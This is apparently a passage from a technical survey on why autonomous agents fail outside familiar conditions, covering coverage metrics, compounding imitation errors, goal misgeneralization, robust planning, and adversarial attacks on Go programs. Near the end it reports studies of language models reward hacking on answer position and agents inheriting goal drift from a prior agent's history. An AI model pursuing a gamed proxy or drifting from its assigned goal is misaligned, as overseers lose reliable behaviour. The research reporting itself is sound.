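Position and speed are continuous, so anyone counting states must first decide how finely to divide these values. Doctor and colleagues call their choice of precision "somewhat arbitrary". Balancing the pole may be impossible if the cart's position is recorded only as "left", "middle" or "right", but with steps of a thousandth of a unit, many of the states would be practically identical.

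The two-dimensional version has four variables, so dividing each one ten times more finely raises its count of situations from 10^6 to 10^10. The three-dimensional version with one ball has sixteen variables, so its count rises from 10^24 to 10^40. With only three values per variable, the two counts would be 81 and about 43 million. The three-dimensional count is always larger, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how finely the variables are divided, so the number of variables, four against sixteen, is a more reliable comparison.

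The state count for Monopoly has the same weakness. Doctor and colleagues put the upper limit at about 10^80 states, partly because they let each of four players and the bank hold any sum up to about $20,000. That makes 20,000^5, or 3.2 × 10^21, combinations of cash. Rounding to the nearest $100 leaves about 3.2 × 10^11, which reduces the total by a factor of 10^10 and would probably change few of a player's decisions.

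A sensible rule is to separate two values only if the agent should act differently on them. The underwater vehicle's designers did something like this when they grouped its sensor readings into boxes. But the rule requires knowing which differences matter, and that may change in a new environment. For example, two slightly different tilts may require the same push under normal gravity, but under strong gravity one of them may be too large to recover from.

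### Comparing combinations instead of counting states

Software testers have long faced more combinations than they can try. One of their methods is to test small groups of variables together, since interactions between two, three or four components account for most software faults. The ten weather factors have over a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of settings, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to set each pair. An eleventh factor adds only 160 pairs, and a single test covers dozens of pairs.

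Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a way of comparing two sets of data. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of t-way combinations in one set that are absent from the other. With deployment data D and training data T, it is:

coverage difference = |Dᵗ \ Tᵗ| / |Dᵗ|

Dᵗ is the set of all combinations of t settings that occur in the deployment data, Tᵗ is the same set for the training data, and Dᵗ \ Tᵗ contains the combinations found only in deployment. The result is 0 if training included every combination in Dᵗ and 1 if it included none of them.

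Suppose a delivery robot is trained in three situations: a clear day on a paved road, a rainy day on a paved road, and a clear night on gravel. It is then used on a rainy night on a paved road and a clear day on gravel. Each individual setting appeared in training, so the difference for t = 1 is 0. The two new situations contain six pairs of settings, and three of them (night with rain, night with paving, and day with gravel) never occurred in training, so the difference for t = 2 is 3/6 = 0.5. Both triples are new, so the difference for t = 3 is 1.

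Earlier coverage measures compared a data set with every possible combination. Critics objected that most of those combinations never occur naturally. Comparing two real data sets avoids this problem, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals, which customers often lack. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) recounts the finding by the measure's originators that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model.

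### Does the coverage difference predict errors?

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, the amount of ink, and where the image fell on a map of image types that a second network had learned. They then compared pairs of these factors.

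| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images that training lacked | Pairs in training that rotated images lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The third column is the natural measure of what is new to the network, but it does not rise steadily as accuracy falls. The reverse comparison in the last column does, and Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on it. It may rise because strongly rotated images occupy fewer parts of the map. If so, it indicates general dissimilarity more than the number of new combinations.

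The expected relationship held better for individual images. At every angle, the network did worse on images that contained at least one unseen pair. At 45°, it was right on 18% of these images and 49% of the others. But only 1,683 of the 10,000 images at 45° contained an unseen pair, so about three quarters of the network's mistakes at that angle were on images whose pairs were all familiar.

The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the learned map, the correlation disappeared, because rotating an image barely changes its ink or its loops. Someone who did not know the images would be rotated would have had no particular reason to include a factor that responds to rotation.

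Coverage difference measures whether a combination occurs, not how often, so it would stay at zero if a shift changed only how often each situation occurs. In a second experiment, Cody and colleagues trained one network on images at 15° and another on a mixture of 0°, 15° and 30°, then tested both on 30,000 images at 30°, 45° and 60°. The coverage differences were almost the same, 0.078 and 0.070. But 1,337 test images contained a pair that the first network had not seen in training, compared with only 232 for the second.

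Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, moved from images of digits to six data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They separated the test cases that a classifier got right from those it got wrong and compared each group with the training data in the reverse direction. The two groups almost always differed. But a small group contains fewer combinations regardless of its contents, and an accurate classifier makes few errors, so part of the difference may reflect the number of errors rather than their kind. That would also explain why they found larger differences for more accurate classifiers.

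Cody and Freeman describe the usefulness of coverage measures as "highly dataset-dependent", a finding from earlier work that they saw again in their own. To reduce this dependence, they tried metric learning, which re-describes the data so that examples from different classes lie further apart. Across six data sets and three sizes of combination, the best of three such methods increased the difference in 10 of 18 cases, left it about the same in 5 and reduced it in 3, all of them for rice. Picking the best method each time favours metric learning, but they still conclude that "significant dataset-dependence remains".

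All of these tests used classifiers, which label a fixed set of examples. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so its deployment data are not fixed in advance. A low coverage difference on data somebody else collected is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a classifier.

### State-space explosion

Defence testers encountered the same multiplication of situations when they began to evaluate machines that make their own decisions. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, call it "state-space explosion". Their state space is larger than the set S of a Markov decision process because it includes not only the outside world but also the contents of the machine's memory and the paths its software can take.

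An anti-lock braking system checks a simple sensor against a threshold to determine whether to pump the brakes. Engineers can test that decision thoroughly because it depends on so few variables. As cars combine more sensors and control more of the driving, exhaustive testing eventually becomes impossible.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that random sampling, the usual way to test a space too large to search, fails for autonomous systems. A sample supports a claim about reliability only if it resembles the situations the machine will meet in use, and nobody is likely to know the distribution of those situations, even when no enemy is involved. The sample would also have to be very large, since showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. And because the machine's response can change abruptly between similar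 conditions, it may fail under conditions that lie between two where it succeeded.

They propose searching for problem areas instead, and recording what the machine perceived, how it reasoned and why it chose an action, so testers can diagnose failures. Confidence would then rest on an argument that combines many kinds of evidence. Engineers already combine evidence this way for explosives, whose permitted risk of catastrophe is too low to confirm by testing.

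### Choosing which conditions to test

Seven years later, the Department of Defense estimated that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may encounter "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions". Its guidebook lists eight terrain-related factors besides the ten for weather. If each of these eighteen factors had four settings, there would be about 69 billion combinations, not counting bystanders, teammates or an enemy.

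The recommended approach starts with a small part of the system, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it. Testers run that part through large batches of fast simulations to find the conditions in which it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. They drop those conditions and save the slow, realistic tests for the "maximum value" conditions in between. If the realistic results agree with the simulations, the testers add more components or a wider range of conditions and repeat the cycle. If the results disagree, the simulation is probably wrong, and the testers repair it and run the batch again.

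For example, a detector might find almost every vehicle when visibility is above 800 metres and almost none when it is below 200. Field tests would then concentrate on visibility between 200 and 800 metres. This saves money because, measured by entropy, a test with an even chance of success can yield 1 bit of information, while one that the detector passes 99% of the time yields at most 0.08 bits on average.

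Several techniques help testers find the conditions worth testing. With design of experiments, a branch of statistics, testers vary many factors together to learn as much as possible from each test. In sequential testing, they use the results so far to choose the next test. Software can also generate random scenarios, or search for boundaries where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. For simulations with too many variables, the department suggests dividing the state space into parts, merging variables that change together, or taking larger samples.

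Sparrow and colleagues had warned that design of experiments could not guarantee adequate coverage of such a space. The department's advice is compatible with that warning if the method is used only to help choose tests. The guidebook is less careful when it describes modelling and simulation as a way to address all operating conditions and edge cases, although it also says that the number of possible interactions with the world "effectively prohibits comprehensive system testing".

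Dropping conditions is also risky if the simulation is wrong about them. Realistic tests can expose a simulation's errors only in the conditions where testers run them, and this procedure directs testers away from conditions that look safe. The underwater vehicle's simulator had no sensor noise, so after a large batch of runs, testers could have classified almost the whole ocean as easy. Running a few live tests on randomly chosen discarded conditions would help protect against such errors with little extra work.

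## Why does one unfamiliar state lead to more of them?

Testers can choose an agent's starting conditions, but the agent's own actions largely determine which states come next. If a program that learned to drive from a good driver's examples drifts towards the edge of the road, it gets a view of the road that those examples didn't include. It is then more likely to steer wrongly, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on. A changed environment gives the program more chances to make the first mistake.

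### How errors compound

The clearest mathematics on this comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded state and action as a separate example, as in training a classifier. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on how badly such an agent can perform.

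Let a run last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance per step that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. As long as the learner copies correctly, it stays in those states and ε applies. After its first mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε says nothing about how it will do. At worst, it then pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, so:

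extra cost ≤ T × Tε = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the expected loss is 10. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected loss would be Tε = 0.1. When mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is about 5 rather than 10, because a later first mistake leaves fewer steps to spoil. A first mistake at step 60, for example, can spoil only 41 steps. The expected loss is still roughly fifty times what it would be if mistakes were isolated.

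The quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For the same ε and T, the formula they quote gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence.

An unfamiliar environment raises the agent's chance of making a first mistake at each step. If the agent never recovers from a mistake, it loses an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step run when that chance is 0.001, but about 37 when it is 0.01. The loss is smaller in many real tasks because the agent can recover. For example, a car slightly off centre can usually steer back.

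### Corrections in the learner's own states

A learner can get back on course only if it has learned how, and an expert who never drifts doesn't demonstrate this. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then acts for itself, while the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. The learner retrains on the original data plus these corrections, and the cycle repeats.

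To see why this helps, imagine that the learner controls the first part of a run and the expert takes over for the rest. Letting the learner keep control for one step longer changes one action. With probability ε that action is wrong, and it then adds at most u to the total cost, even with the expert in charge afterwards. Extending the learner's control from no steps to all T of them adds up T such differences:

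extra cost ≤ uTε

If u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. If the expert needs five steps at full cost to repair a mistake, the bound is 0.5. If nobody can repair it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. Corrections therefore help most where mistakes are reversible.

ε also means something different in the second bound, where it is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. Those states may be messier than the expert's, so an error rate of 0.001 could be harder to achieve. DAgger's formal guarantee also adds a constant, which more rounds of training can reduce. DAgger needs an expert who can answer for every state the learner visits, which could be expensive.

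Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A policy that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. A policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing next to an obstacle. The policy trained with DAgger also got stuck there in early rounds, but it received corrections and learned to get out.

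### When growth is slower, and when it is much faster

The quadratic bound long supported the view that learning from recordings alone is inherently worse than learning with live corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the difference is smaller than the bound suggests if training uses the logarithmic loss, which is also commonly used to train language models. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, rather than a count of wrong actions.

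Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the chance that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. The extra cost is then at most Tρ. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to limit ρ. Minimizing the logarithmic loss over |Π| candidate policies on n recorded runs keeps ρ, with high probability, below a multiple of log|Π| / n, an expression in which the length of the run does not appear.

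For example, suppose this guarantees that ρ is at most 0.1 for runs of 100 steps, so the extra cost is at most 10. For runs of 200 steps and the same number of recordings, ρ is still at most 0.1, and the limit doubles to 20. With ε fixed at 0.001, the older bound would quadruple from 10 to 40. The results are compatible because the older bound holds the error rate per step fixed, while the newer one holds the number of recordings fixed. Longer recordings contain more examples, so the error rate may fall as runs get longer.

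This improvement requires the candidate policies to include the expert's own, which is doubtful when, for example, a robot copies a person who can see things its cameras can't. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, because the quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate rule. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow as T², and live corrections do not prevent this in general.

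Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons other than the length of the run. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but repairing a wrong first action is easy to learn. A learner with access to corrections can therefore learn the repair instead of the first action.

Both analyses assume that a learner can often match the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable for pressing buttons but not for choosing a steering angle, where a learner may come within a hundredth of a degree every time and never be exactly right. If each of these small differences counts as an error, the learner's error rate is 1, and the quadratic bound for 100 steps is 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

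Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their worst-case tasks, the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times a training error that a good learner can achieve, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

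One unfamiliar state can lead to more even in systems that damp out disturbances when left alone. The learner does not know exactly how the system responds to its actions, and the recordings of the expert fit two possible systems. The expert's way of acting in one would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any compromise that imitates the expert well enough makes one of the two systems unstable, so small errors keep growing.

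The proof covers every method of learning from recordings alone, but only if the resulting policy is smooth, has no memory, and is equally random in every state. Popular robot-learning techniques that fall outside those limits include action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time without checking its sensors in between, and diffusion policies, whose actions can be more random in some states than in others.

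In a simulation of the hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy did better than plain behaviour cloning, and that chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But applying no control, or random control, eventually produced smaller errors than any learned policy. This suggests that chunking helped partly because the robot reacted less often, which let the system's natural damping reduce more of the error.

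Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the exponential growth of errors, a remedy that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies alongside chunking. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

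| What is fixed | Main conditions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε in the expert's states | Learner can match actions exactly | At most εT² |
| Error rate ε in the learner's own states | Each mistake adds at most u | At most uεT |
| Number of recordings, with logarithmic loss | Predictable expert among the candidates; same parameters at every step | Limit grows in proportion to T |
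| Number of recordings, with continuous actions | Unknown dynamics; smooth policy without memory | In the worst tasks, grows at least as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling |

Tasks like those in the last row exist, but they are not typical. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous joint commands and found that its loss did not grow with the length of the run once they had scaled the total reward to a fixed range. Loss did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, though longer strings also needed a more complex expert. The length of a run alone is therefore a poor predictor of loss. Whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, and whether it has practiced doing so, matters more.

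### Not knowing which environment it is in

An agent that learns from reward gets practice in the states its own mistakes lead to, but only in its training environments, where it may eventually stop making mistakes. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) used pictures of clothing to show what can then go wrong.

In one experiment, an agent sees a picture and guesses its label. It loses one point for each wrong guess and must keep guessing the same picture's label until it is right. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the correct label. A standard algorithm learned to do that by choosing one fixed answer for each picture. When its answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer forever.

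Suppose an agent thinks a picture has a 60% chance of showing a coat and a 40% chance of showing a shirt. If these probabilities are accurate and it always guesses "coat", it never gets the right answer for 40% of such pictures. With a limit of 20 guesses per picture, it makes an average of 8 wrong guesses. Another agent has the same knowledge of clothes but rules out "coat" if that guess fails. It always succeeds by the second guess and makes an average of 0.4 wrong guesses.

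An agent without memory cannot rule anything out, so its best option is to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of that label's probability. Here, that means guessing "coat" 55% of the time and "shirt" 45%. With no limit on guesses, it averages about one wrong guess.

The picture determines the label, so the agent observes the full state. But it doesn't know which rule connects pictures to labels, because several rules fit its training data. Ghosh and colleagues treat the unknown rule as a hidden part of the state. In their model, each run begins with a random draw of one environment, M, from those consistent with training, weighted by probability. The state then becomes (M, s), but the agent observes only s. They call the result an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed Markov decision process whose hidden part comes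 from the agent's limited knowledge.

If the probabilities are right, a policy's average score in this model equals its expected score in the real, unknown environment. The best policy for a new environment is then the best policy for a partially observed one, and such policies generally need memory. A failed action is evidence about M, and a good policy uses it. Language-model agents that retry failed approaches fail to use such evidence.

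The best policy may not be ideal in any single environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it would misread more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows works better in a new zoo.

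Computing the best policy exactly is rarely practical, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalizes each one for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales these to sum to 1, so an action that only one policy favours still has a substantial chance of being chosen. For example, if three policies give "left" 90% and the fourth gives "right" 80%, a plain average would give "right" about 28%, but LEEP gives it 47%.

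Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP in 2021 on four games from Procgen, a collection of games whose levels a program generates. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. LEEP clearly beat PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in three games and matched it in the fourth. When the researchers cut the training levels in a maze game to 50, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than before training, when it acted randomly. LEEP avoided this decline.

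Ghosh and colleagues chose these games because earlier work had found large drops in performance on new levels, so the results do not show how much LEEP would help elsewhere. They also concede that a few policies only crudely approximate the full range of environments consistent with the training. LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it can vary its actions but cannot rule out one that has just failed.

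### When skill survives but the goal does not

In all these cases, the agent becomes less competent once it leaves familiar states. Another agent may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization. They use "goal" to mean only what the agent's behaviour appears to aim at.

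Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent crosses a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the dangers skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training, so the reward did not determine which of them the agent would learn.

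To test whether the agent was heading for the final wall instead of the coin, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time. In the tuple, moving the coin changes only the starting state, and the agent's knowledge of how the game works remains correct. A test that measured only whether the agent survived and finished the level would have missed the failure.

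A capable agent that pursues the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can reach harmful states that a clumsy agent rarely would. Langosco and colleagues found that a little variety in training helped greatly in CoinRun, where the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

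*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why very rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In one of the paper's games, a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels, always running to the corner lowers the mouse's average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore leave that behavior in place.

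In two of three games, agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels kept pursuing the wrong goal until the right goal called for different behaviour in about 10% of the levels. In the third game, about 1% was enough. Training that concentrated on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score did better in most cases, and 1% was then enough in the cheese game. But in a game about collecting keys and opening chests, one version of this method did worse than the random mixture because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. Widening the training set can therefore correct a goal, but the share of these levels needed varies at least tenfold between simple games.

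It is also hard to guess which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

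However, Brown and Young found that their agents' choices in the mazes were fairly consistent. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar, and gave each object a score for how strongly the agent preferred it. For 90% of the pairs held back from the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Many agents had trained on one object and then on another, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent's latest training goal therefore doesn't fully predict what it will pursue in a new environment.

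Similar failures occur in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A, and the models learned to favour that position instead of the correct answer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to act as "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob", who did the reverse.

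They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model had not lost the ability to answer; the training had selected Alice. The experiment shows that reward can produce such a failure, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because Barzdukas and colleagues planted both behaviours.

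A language-model agent can also lose its goal partway through a task. Its observations include the record of earlier steps, so a bad start can put it in an unfamiliar state that leads to worse ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a simulated stock-trading task the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed from its goal. Models that otherwise kept to the goal often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently among those tested.

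## What does an opponent add that chance does not?

Suppose an autonomous boat always fails in one particular situation, which arises by chance once in a million runs. The probability that it arises at least once in 1,000 test runs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%, so the boat will almost certainly pass. Even with a million test runs, there is a 37% chance that the situation never arises. An opponent who knows about the situation and can steer the boat into it on half of all attempts raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in two, even though the boat and the sea haven't changed.

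Testing in typical conditions estimates an agent's average performance, weighted by how often each situation arises. An opponent can change those frequencies, so a good average is weak evidence of how the agent will perform against one. One alternative is to judge a policy by its worst case.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities, P, with a whole collection of possible ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the resulting problem as a game. The designer chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary called Nature then chooses the dynamics that are worst for that policy. The designer looks for the policy that does best under those rules:

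max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under the dynamics P. The uncertainty set U contains every P that the designer considers plausible. For example, a designer with records of past runs might include in U all transition probabilities within 0.05 of the recorded frequencies. If this set has a 95% chance of containing the true dynamics, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of having an expected return no lower than its worst case over U. That guarantee may no longer hold if an opponent changes tactics after the designer has collected the records, because the new dynamics may lie outside U.

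For an arbitrary set of permitted transitions, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows this with an example in which the agent has no choices and earns a reward only in its starting state, so Nature tries to keep it away from that state. Transitions from different states are linked because the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. Nature would do best with a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which no known method can determine efficiently for every large network. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is this hard in general.

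Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the set is rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, Nature chooses the dynamics in each state independently of its choices in other states. In an sa-rectangular set, it also chooses independently for each action. The name comes from geometry. If x and y can each take any value within fixed limits, whatever the other's value, the possible pairs form a rectangle.

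Nature's task then looks like the agent's own, with a separate choice to make in each state. For an sa-rectangular set, a computer can find the best guaranteed return from each state, V(s), by repeating this calculation until the values settle:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

### Why wide sets give timid policies

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular sets are known for producing overcautious policies. For example, if a steady current slows a boat on its way up a channel, the same current helps it on the way back. A rectangular set drops that connection, so Nature can turn the current against the boat in both directions. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes the more general objection that transitions in different states often depend on the same underlying causes.

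An opponent can also combine misfortunes that would rarely occur together by chance. Suppose a direct route has ten channels, each of which takes one hour, or three if obstructed, while a detour always takes 18 hours. A rectangular set lets Nature obstruct all ten channels, so the planner assumes the direct route takes 30 hours and chooses the detour. But if each channel independently has a 10% chance of being obstructed, all ten are obstructed on only one trip in ten billion, and the direct route takes 12 hours on average.

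Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, instead limit the number of states in which the dynamics can depart from normal. With a limit of two, the direct route takes at most 14 hours, and the planner uses it. But this limit makes the computation hard again. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that finding the best deterministic policy under such a limit is in a class of problems that are probably even harder than the tour problem.

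Mannor and colleagues argue that everything rarely goes wrong at once. That is a good objection when the trouble comes from chance, but an opponent may well arrange for several things to go wrong on the same day. Opponents still have limited resources, and someone with two patrol boats can obstruct only two channels. A budget therefore seems a sensible model of an opponent too, though its size has to come from knowledge of the opponent's forces rather than from weather records.

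A wide set can also make learning during a run useless. In a version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without memory can guarantee a return of only about 2.4, by choosing at random every time. An agent with memory can guarantee about 4.3, by choosing at random once and using the result to choose correctly from then on. If the set is widened so that an opponent can switch the doors before each choice, memory no longer raises the guarantee.

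Now let Nature give the first door any probability p of leading to the reward and the second door 1 − p. Nature can choose p = 1/2, which makes every attempt a coin toss, so the agent learns nothing from its first result. No policy can guarantee more than 2.4. Adding possibilities that may never occur reduces the agent's guaranteed return by nearly half.

In this basic model, Nature also fixes the dynamics before the run begins. Real opponents can react to what the agent does, and some can also interfere with its sensors.

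### Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. Such opponents win by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. They are otherwise poor players, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs easily beat them. KataGo lost even though Go should help a program withstand an opponent, since the rules are fixed, each player has a limited choice of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

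Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against a frozen copy of each defended program. The opponents could see how the program's neural network evaluated any position, but not the network's parameters. Two of the defences were forms of adversarial training, in which an agent practises against attacks designed to beat it.

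The results depend on how much searching the program does before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Defence | Design | Results against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attacks | KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits to one opponent and 65% at 4,096 visits to another; an updated version lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
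| Nine rounds of attack and defence | In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent, which then trained against the improved program | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to the last opponent in the series; lost 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, to one trained separately |
| A different neural network | A vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

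Both kinds of adversarial training worked well on attacks the program had practised against. After the first, KataGo never lost to Wang and colleagues' original opponent. After the second, it beat every earlier opponent in the series most of the time. But some new attacks still worked reliably, and most of these belonged to the same family as the original. A human who understands the original attack finds the variations about equally easy to handle, so the programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

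The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks, which process the board starting from small neighbourhoods, cause the weakness. Several strong Go programs share the weakness, and they probably all use such networks. The vision transformer had the same weakness, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games even to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, the usual training method, in which a program meets only opponents that play like itself.

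Attacking also took relatively little computing power. The opponent that beat the first defence 91% of the time needed only 6% as much as the program had used in training, and the separately trained opponent in the second row needed less than 5%. Still, that second opponent nearly always lost when the program searched more, whereas the original attack had carried over quickly to higher search levels. Adversarial training made Go programs harder to beat but did not make them safe. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024.

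Opponents can also take away an agent's options. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary learned which actions to remove from players of small poker games. In one of the games, the player's average reward fell from −0.06 before the attack to −1.9 after 25 rounds. The players did not recover even with three times as much training under the restrictions. They may have failed to adapt, or the adversary may have removed actions that every good policy needs. Measuring regret, the loss compared with the best available action, would help to distinguish these explanations.

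### What opponents change in the field

*The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a report on lessons from Ukraine, defines deception as deliberately misleading an enemy into actions that serve one's own goals. Random noise can make an agent fire at an empty field or at a hospital, whereas a deceiver tries to choose which mistake the agent makes.

Some of the simplest interference affects navigation and communications. Jamming drowns out a signal, such as satellite navigation or the radio link between a drone and its pilot, while spoofing substitutes a false one. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have jammed drones heavily. Without satellite positions, a drone can estimate where it is from its speed and heading, but the error grows as it flies. If the error is 2% of the distance travelled, the estimate will be off by 200 metres after 10 km.

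A drone can detect jamming because the signal disappears. A drone that accepts a spoofed position gets no such warning unless it can compare the position with something else, such as a camera view of the ground. A drone that flies itself does not need a radio link to an operator, but it relies more heavily on its own perception, which an opponent can attack with decoys.

According to Finabel (2025), a centre for cooperation between European armies, a decoy's effectiveness depends on its realism, placement and cost. A realistic decoy has to match the real equipment's appearance, heat, electromagnetic emissions and radar signature. The probability of an observation given the state, p(o | s), is then much the same whether the state contains a missile launcher or an imitation.

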